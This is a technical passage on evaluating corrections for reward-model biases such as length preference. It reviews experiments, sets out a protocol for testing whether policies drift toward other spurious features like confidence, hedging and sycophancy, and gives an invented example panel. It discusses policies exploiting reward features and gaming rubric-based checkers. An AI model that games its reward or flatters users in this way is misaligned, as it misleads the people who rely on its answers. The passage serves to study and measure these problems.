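Lamparth and colleagues compared the corrections on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' bias tests. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to generate 64 answers to each prompt, then selected the answer each reward model scored highest, with and without each correction. They fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on others, using 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K problems.

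On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. With the probe, the within-prompt average fell to 0.035. The next table gives each reward model's within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rate of the answers it chose after the correction against those it chose before.

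| Reward model | Correlation, original | With calibration | With probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

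Calibration turned three preferences for longer answers into preferences for shorter ones, as in the small example. But the rise in the average size of the correlation is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from one reward model, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Without that model, the average would have fallen from 0.107 to 0.088.

The GSM8K results make the point more clearly:

| Reward model | Correlation, original | With calibration | With probe | Accuracy, original | With calibration | With probe |
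|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Before calibration, the four newer reward models' scores hardly varied with solution length within a problem. After calibration, all four tended to give longer solutions higher scores, and the average absolute correlation between length and score rose from 0.02 to 0.12. If harder problems tend to have longer, lower-scoring solutions, that would explain the direction, but the team did not test whether they do.

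Calibration and the probe mostly had small effects on the chosen answers. Calibration lowered average accuracy on GSM8K from 62.1% to 61.2%, largely because the AllenAI model lost 3.6 points. The probe raised the average to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the average for the four newer models did not change.

The within-prompt correlation was a better guide than the pooled one, but it also failed in some cases. Of the ten combinations of reward model and correction on AlpacaEval, nine had a win rate significantly different from 50%. In seven of those nine, the win rate was above 50% when the correlation had moved closer to zero and below 50% when it had moved further away. The other two were large exceptions. The probe nearly eliminated the AllenAI model's correlation but produced the worst win rate in the table, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B chose better answers after calibration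 had given it the strongest length preference of all. The win rate is also an imperfect measure, since Lamparth and colleagues note that it can change with the length of the chosen answers even though it is meant to control for length.

They present the experiment as an instance of the gap between fixed test sets and policy outputs. But an evaluator can compute both correlations from the same set of answers, and so can avoid part of this failure without training or selecting anything. The experiment is therefore better evidence against pooled correlations than for the impossibility theorem. It also measured only length, so the losses could be either overcorrection or harmful bias substitution.

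The comparison may favour the probe somewhat. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the paper that introduced the probe and the paper that reports this experiment. The team ran calibration at its standard settings and did not tune it for each reward model. Huang and colleagues also used those settings for all their reward models.

### How well benchmark accuracy predicts a policy's quality

The theorem allows test scores to be informative on average, and Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that they are. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a different share of the training pairs for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations in which the true reward is known exactly.

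They measured each substitute's accuracy on RewardBench and optimised a policy against it, using best-of-N selection and PPO. To compare the results, they calculated how much of the possible improvement each policy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{sub}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two are policies optimised with identical settings against the substitute and against the true reward. If optimising against the true reward gains 2 points and optimising against the substitute gains 1.5, the ratio is 0.75.

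The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues report 0.67 for PPO with a moderate penalty. Benchmark accuracy is therefore useful for comparing reward models that differ a good deal, but it is a poor guide for choosing between close competitors, because reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. The weaker correlation for PPO makes sense, since PPO can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N selection can.

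#### Changing the test set

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from building a test set with answers from the model that the developers are about to train. Using that model's answers lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N selection and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. The most predictive pairs matched a very good answer with a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N selection. A strongly optimised policy writes answers that score near the top, so the reward model's errors do the most damage in that range, which answers sampled before training seldom reach.

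The choice of test prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For best-of-N selection on mathematics problems, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for chat, code or safety prompts. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes a policy's answers to the others. Rewording the test prompts made accuracy a worse predictor for PPO, and the effect grew with the share of reworded prompts. According to Lamparth and colleagues, adding more answers per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

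These results provide little evidence about corrections for a specific bias. The ten reward models differ in how many of their training labels were randomly wrong. Biases that come from the shared training data or the shared starting model are likely to be present in all ten, including whichever one serves as the true reward. If all ten favour long answers, a policy that writes longer answers will score higher on the model used as the true reward. The experiment therefore tests whether accuracy detects label noise, but a developer who has corrected a length bias needs to know whether accuracy detects a change in what the reward model favours.

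*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that varies style, provides similar evidence. Reward models that scored higher on it also selected better answers to coding and mathematics problems in a best-of-N test. That test used a single policy, a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, and tasks whose answers can be checked with a program or a reference answer. Stylistic biases probably do less harm on such tasks than in open-ended conversation.

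### Matching the reward model to the policy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a general argument for caution about fixed test sets. During training, a reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, so its accuracy on other prompts and other models' answers may be misleading if these are very different from what it scores in training.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models can score well on the benchmark and do well in best-of-N selection, yet produce worse policies when used for PPO. This happened when the reward model started from a different model family than the policy, or when its training data didn't include the kind of prompts used in PPO.

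Large differences in benchmark score also corresponded to only small differences in policy performance among four of the well-matched reward models. Their benchmark scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7, while the average results of the policies trained on them with PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4. The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the policy with the third-best average result. The benchmark was much better at identifying reward models that the team had deliberately made worse by training them on reversed preferences.

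Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models' preferences for the writing styles of particular language models may explain part of the benefit of matching. Lamparth and colleagues consider the finding consistent with their theorem, in which the outcome depends on the reference policy. These experiments don't test the theorem directly, because they compared different reward models without correcting any of them, while the theorem concerns one correction used with several policies.

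Two earlier studies, which Lamparth and colleagues summarise, found cases where a reward model with higher benchmark accuracy did not produce a better policy. In one of them, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison and colleagues used four reward models with 13 or 70 billion parameters to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average score, and one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. However, the policies' averages differed by at most 1.2 points, and each came from a single run. The team also used a lower KL coefficient for the larger reward models, so the reward model was not the only difference between runs.

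The other study, by Shen and colleagues in 2023, is closer to the situation of a developer who has just corrected a reward model, because it compares one model before and after a change. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of similar instructions that call for different answers. Its accuracy on ordinary preference tests changed by at most one point, but human raters found the policy trained with the new version useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the policy trained with the old one. This too was a single run, and the study did not measure whether the model's reliance on any spurious feature had changed.

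## How to run an off-target evaluation

A developer who has corrected a reward model for one feature needs to know whether the policy's answers improved and whether the policy now exploits another feature. Fixed test sets cannot always show this, so the developer has to compare policies optimised against the original reward model with policies optimised against the corrected one. Most of the steps below follow recommendations by Lamparth and colleagues.

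### Choosing the panel

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy. They also suggest tracking formatting, hedging and position, plus any biases that an automated search finds in the reward model being evaluated. The table gives one way to measure each feature in a policy's outputs.

| Feature | Measurement | Suitable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens per answer | Ordinary requests |
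| Expressed confidence | Probability the policy states for its own answer | Factual questions with known answers |
| Sycophancy | Share of correct answers the policy abandons when the user objects | Questions with known answers, followed by an objection |
| Hedging | Share of answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure" | Factual questions |
| Formatting | Bold markers, headers and list items per 1,000 characters | Requests that do not ask for a format |
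| Position | How often the policy picks the first option | Multiple-choice questions with the options in every order |
| Biases found by search | Share of answers with the feature, such as an unsourced quotation | Topics where the search found the bias |

Formatting should be measured as markers per 1,000 characters rather than per answer. Any successful length correction shortens answers, so the count per answer would fall even if the policy formatted its text as densely as before.

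The prompts have to give each feature a chance to appear. To test sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions in which the user expresses an opinion, because a neutral question contains little to agree with. To test vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw.

An automated search finds features that raise a reward model's score, but a policy may not learn to produce them. The evaluator therefore has to measure these features again in the policy's outputs.

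### Keeping some features back

The evaluator next decides which off-target features the team may watch while tuning the correction and which to hold out until the end. Picking a setting by its measured effect on a watched feature can hide a large drift in that feature. Suppose 20 settings all raise confidence by 0.2 standard deviations, and the team measures each rise with a standard error of 0.1. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.01, so if the team picks the setting with the lowest estimate, confidence will seem almost unchanged. A new measurement of that setting would average 0.2.

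Fresh data fixes that error, but a team may also find a setting that actually prevents drift, but only in the features it watched. The team can detect this only by testing held-out features. At least one of these should correlate with the targeted feature among answers to the same prompt, since the linear model predicts the largest drifts in such features. Someone outside the team can measure those correlations on the reference policy's answers and choose the held-out features without disclosing them.

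A published panel loses value because developers who know its features can add counterfactual pairs for each one to their training data. A good score then shows that the training worked on those features, but it is weak evidence of robustness to features that nobody trained on.

*RewardExplainer* finds a reward model's biases and then trains the model to resist them. It rewrites rejected answers to contain the biases, keeps the pairs in which the chosen answer is still better, and fine-tunes the reward model on those pairs. Every bias used this way becomes a targeted feature. To get a held-out test, a developer could split the discovered biases at random, train on one part and test on the other.

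Work from 2026 offers only partial versions of such a test. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model that gives each behaviour a separate weight. When the team fitted the weights to a language model's preferences, sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution guiding those preferences discourages it. Penalising sycophancy made policies less sensitive to users' stated opinions. The training texts were poems and mathematical solutions, and the effect carried over to held-out arguments. The result covers only sycophancy, so it does not show what happened to other biases.

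*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a method that optimises for the worst case among a set of possible rewards. Lamparth and colleagues report that the linear version of this method did worse on unseen features.

### Testing the reward model

Counterfactual pairs show whether the correction changed the reward model's reliance on each feature. The evaluator creates the pairs with at least two rewriters, because different rewriters' edits can give very different results, and then scores the same pairs with the original and the corrected model.

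The evaluator should divide each average difference by the standard deviation of the model's scores for responses to the same prompt. Suppose adding a list raises the score by 0.6 points before the correction and 0.5 points after it, while the standard deviation falls from 2.0 to 1.25. The model's reliance on lists has risen from 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, even though the raw effect has shrunk.

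This test takes little enough compute to run on every setting, and it helps explain later drift. If a policy becomes more confident but the reward model doesn't rely on confidence any more than before, the likely cause is a correlation between confidence and the targeted feature.

The test cannot replace a policy comparison. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, the correction for paragraph breaks seemed to backfire on fixed pairs, but intervening on the paragraph-break neurons improved results on downstream alignment benchmarks.

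### Testing policy outputs

The policy comparison needs at least two reference policies from different model families, because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. The evaluator optimises each policy against the original reward model and against the corrected one.

Best-of-N selection is the least compute-intensive way to run an off-target evaluation. For example, the evaluator samples 64 answers to each of 500 prompts and finds the top-scoring answer to each prompt under each reward model. Both models score the same answers, so any drift comes from the prompts on which their top-scoring answers differ.

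Picking the top answer ignores the scale of the scores. The evaluator can instead pick answer $i$ at random with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

As the number of samples grows, this rule converges to the optimum of the penalised objective. But at the small values of $\beta$ common in training, it nearly always picks the highest-scoring answer, and 64 samples may include nothing close to what a trained policy would write.

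A short PPO or GRPO run can reach such answers. Repeating it with several random seeds is necessary because training runs can differ by more than the sampling error within a run. Lamparth and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their GRPO experiment by resampling both the runs and the questions, which accounts for both sources of error.

With plain PPO, the evaluator should also test a version of the corrected reward model whose scores are rescaled to their original spread. Otherwise, weaker optimisation could be mistaken for an effect of the correction. GRPO divides rewards by their spread during training, as do PPO implementations that standardise each batch of rewards. With these methods, the evaluator should also report the spread of scores during training.

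The judge of true reward should not share the reward model's instructions. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), in which a weak language model checked a policy's answers against a rubric. A stronger panel of judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the checker newly marked as met at first, and 65% by the end of training. In a single run, judges without the rubric rated the trained policy above its starting point only on completeness, and below it on factual correctness, relevance and overall quality.

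### What to report

A reader needs the following information to check the verdict:

1. The panel, including how the team measured each feature, which features it treated as spurious, and which it held out. The team should fix all of this before testing.
2. Each feature's average for every reference policy, before optimisation and after optimisation against each reward model.
3. The change in true reward, and how the judge differs from the reward model.
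4. The standard deviation of scores on a fixed set before and after the correction, and any rescaling.
5. Reliance on the targeted feature within prompts as well as across them.
6. The optimisation method, with $N$ or $\beta$, the number of steps and the number of runs.
7. The data behind the correction, and whether the verdict changes when the team estimates the correction from a second dataset, such as one with human labels instead of a language model's.
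8. For a correction of several features, whether the team removed them together or in sequence.

For linear corrections to a fixed reward, removing features together gives the same result as removing them one at a time. The results can differ if a correction is nonlinear, or if the team estimates each correction from scores that the previous one changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting both versions in those cases.

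### Tolerance bands and multiple comparisons

No measured drift is exactly zero, so the evaluator needs a band around zero within which a change does not count. Lamparth and colleagues base it on the noise in the measurement:

$$\varepsilon_j = z \times \text{SE}(\Delta_j),$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the drift in feature $j$, SE is its standard error, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm. A band of one standard error would flag about 32% of features that had not drifted. The multiplier of 1.96 assumes a large sample. For a comparison of two groups of four training runs, based on one average per run, it should be about 2.45.

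True reward has its own band. If a feature drifts and true reward rises by less than the true-reward band, the result counts as neutral bias substitution, because the study has not established a gain.

A noise-based band narrows as the study gets larger, so even trivial drifts will fall outside it in a very large study, while almost any correction can pass in a small one. Lamparth and colleagues therefore also allow bands set as a fraction of the feature's original value, and note that the two kinds of band can give different results.

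A stricter approach is to set the largest acceptable drift in advance, such as 3 percentage points in either direction, and call a feature stable only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies within that limit. With an estimate of 1 point and a standard error of 2, the interval runs from −2.9 to 4.9. This result would count as no drift under a noise-based band but is inconclusive under the stricter rule.

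A long panel also produces false alarms. With six off-target features and two reference policies, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% significance level is 46% if the 12 tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which raises the critical value of $z$ from 1.96 to 2.87 and keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. Lamparth and colleagues do not make this correction, but an evaluator can report results with and without it to show which drifts depend on it. The rule based on a largest acceptable drift needs no correction, because the panel passes only if every feature does.

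### The partial-correction sweep

If true reward falls, the evaluator can check whether a weaker correction would have helped by repeating the policy comparison with only a fraction $c$ of the correction,

$$r_c(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\,g\,\phi(x,y), \qquad 0<c<1,$$

where $\phi$ is the targeted feature, $g$ is the estimated reliance on it, and $\beta$ stays fixed. If some fraction gives a higher true reward than the original reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the correction removed information that a weaker version cannot recover.

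A sweep over few values can miss a narrow range where the correction helps. The best value's score is also partly due to chance, so the evaluator should test that value again on new prompts.

The GRPO experiment included a small sweep of two penalties, 4 points and 8 points. Average accuracy on factual questions was lower with both penalties than with none, but a much smaller penalty might still raise it. Lamparth and colleagues ran no sweep in their best-of-64 experiment, so the losses there could have either cause.

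### A hypothetical panel

The numbers in this example are invented. A team corrected a reward model's preference for long answers. The team watched bold text and hedging while tuning the correction and held out four other features. The correction reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 2.0 to 1.7, so the team multiplied the corrected scores by 1.18 before training policies with plain PPO.

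The table compares policies trained on the corrected scores with policies trained on the original scores, starting from reference policies A and B. Standard errors are in brackets. Changes in percentages are in percentage points.

| Measure | Role | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Targeted | −55 (6) | −44 (5) |
| Bold markers per 1,000 characters | Tuning | −0.2 (0.2) | +0.2 (0.2) |
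| Answers with a hedge | Tuning | −3.0 (1.2) | −1.0 (1.2) |
| Stated confidence | Held out | +5.0 (1.0) | +1.0 (1.0) |
| Abandons a correct answer | Held out | +1.0 (2.0) | +1.0 (2.0) |
| Picks the first option | Held out | 0.0 (0.8) | +0.5 (0.8) |
| Answers with an unsourced quotation | Held out | +0.5 (0.4) | +0.1 (0.4) |
| Factual accuracy | True reward | −3.0 (1.1) | +3.5 (1.1) |

For A, the rise in confidence exceeds both the ordinary band of 2.0 points and the Bonferroni band of 2.9. The fall in hedging exceeds its ordinary band of 2.4 but not its Bonferroni band of 3.4, so by itself it would be weak evidence. Accuracy fell by more than its band of 2.2. The verdict for A is harmful bias substitution. Reference policy A's average confidence was 76%. It rose to 78% with the original reward model and 83% with the corrected one, so the correction moved the policy further from its starting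 point.

For B, accuracy rose and no off-target feature moved outside its band, so B counts as a successful mitigation under the noise-based rule. But if the team had set 3 points as the largest acceptable drift, the intervals for hedging and abandoned answers would be too wide to show that either feature stayed within that limit. The team would need more data before calling those two features stable.

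The team then tries weaker corrections on A:

| Strength of correction | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| 50% | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| 75% | +0.3 | +3.2 |
| 100% | −3.0 | +5.0 |

With the same standard errors as before, the gain at half strength exceeds its band even after a Bonferroni adjustment for trying three partial strengths, which widens the band to 2.6 points. The full correction was therefore too strong for A. The team still has to confirm the half-strength version with new runs and test it on B. Because the team revised the correction in response to the held-out results, confidence no longer counts as a held-out feature, and the revised version needs a new one.

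### The survey of 30 published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training. Five show true reward falling in at least one setting. Twelve report that true reward rose in policy outputs but do not report how a stated list of off-target features changed. The other thirteen do not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward. None reports enough to certify a successful mitigation, and none measures confidence in policy outputs.

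The five failures include *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2024), which balanced training data by length, and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park and colleagues, 2024), which added a length penalty to DPO.

| Work | Correction | Evidence that true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Balancing data by length | Won 44% of comparisons on one dataset, but 57% on another |
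| *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* | The same method, as a baseline | Won 25% of comparisons and lost 45% |
| Park and colleagues | Length penalty in DPO | Win rate fell from about 56% to 44–45% in one setting |
| Huang and colleagues | Calibration for length | Win rate below 50% for two of five reward models |
| Fein and colleagues | Length probe | Win rate below 50% for one of five reward models |

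Each of these five papers includes evidence of a failure, but that doesn't show that all five methods failed. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* used length balancing only for comparison, and its proposed method won more often than it lost. Park and colleagues described the fall in their win rate as not statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant, although each setting had only one training run.

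The last two failures come from the best-of-64 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, not from the original papers. Huang and colleagues' published results were all favourable. Without the new experiment, the count would be three. Fein and Lamparth helped to develop the probe in the last row, so the survey doesn't spare its authors' own work.

A few of the other classifications are open to question. The survey puts the information penalty of Li and colleagues among the thirteen because their paper does not separate removing bias from improving at tasks. But Li and colleagues compare policies on nine benchmarks and report a higher average with the corrected reward model, so by the standard applied to several other works, the paper could belong with the twelve. Moving it would swap the two counts but not change the conclusion, because the experiment measured no spurious feature other than length.

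RRM, which uses answers from other prompts, is among the twelve. The survey counts length as one of RRM's targets because the method is meant to remove every feature that does not depend on the prompt. If length counts as off-target, RRM has one off-target measurement, still far short of a panel.

CROME, also among the twelve, reports two policy measurements beyond its task results. After DPO, answers from the policy trained with its reward model averaged 3,445 characters, compared with 3,572 with the ordinary reward model. In best-of-N selection, the answers its reward model chose refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often at every $N$. These results have no margins of error, so it is unclear whether the increase in refusals is real.

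The survey does not include *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. That paper counts format features in policy outputs, but the counts are off-target evidence only for the length corrections it used as comparisons.

Lamparth and colleagues do not fully meet their own recommendations either. Their GRPO and best-of-64 experiments each used one reference policy, and length was the only spurious feature they measured in the best-of-64 experiment.

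### Cost and imperfect judges

Best-of-64 selection on 500 prompts with two reference policies and two reward models requires 64,000 answers and 128,000 scores. Only the selected answers, at most 2,000, need feature measurements. Training with two reference policies, two reward models and four seeds takes 16 runs, and a sweep over three partial strengths adds 12 for each reference policy. The GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues used 12 runs to train small add-on weights for a 3-billion-parameter model, and each of their experiments fit on one processor. A sensible plan is to screen settings with counterfactual pairs and best-of-N selection, and to train policies only with the last one or two candidates.

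Benchmark developers could make this evaluation less work by publishing reference policies and sampled answers. They would still need each team to state which features it treats as spurious, so Lamparth and colleagues argue that neither group can solve the problem alone.

Human judgements are harder to scale. With 100 pairs per feature, as in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to detect most of the drifts in the hypothetical panel. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,070 pairs per feature.

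Language models can label more answers, but their errors distort the results. Suppose a judge model flags 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the share of sycophantic answers rises by 10 percentage points, the measured rise will be $10\times(0.8-0.1)$, or 7 points.

The problem is more serious if the judge's errors depend on the targeted feature. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 15% of short non-sycophantic answers but only 10% of long ones. A length correction can then appear to raise sycophancy by 4 points even if the true rate stays at 20%. The evaluator should therefore check the judge against human labels on outputs from both policies.

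The measure of true reward can have the same fault. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested answer length changed. A judge that favours sycophantic answers, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, could rate extra flattery as an improvement. Questions with known answers avoid this problem, but they measure only part of what makes an answer good.

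### "No substitution within the measured panel"

Even a complete evaluation with accurate judges supports only a limited claim, because the policy may exploit a feature that nobody listed. Searching for new biases makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. Lamparth and colleagues therefore propose the wording "no substitution within the measured panel".

The verdict also depends on averages. If a correction makes half of a policy's answers more confident and the other half less confident by the same amount, average confidence does not change and the panel shows no drift. Users would still receive overconfident answers to some questions and needlessly doubtful answers to others. Comparing the full distribution of each feature, or separating results by kind of prompt, would reveal this.

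The result applies to the reference policies, prompts and strength of optimisation that the evaluator tested. A developer who later trains a different model, or trains the same one for much longer, may get a different outcome with the same corrected reward model.
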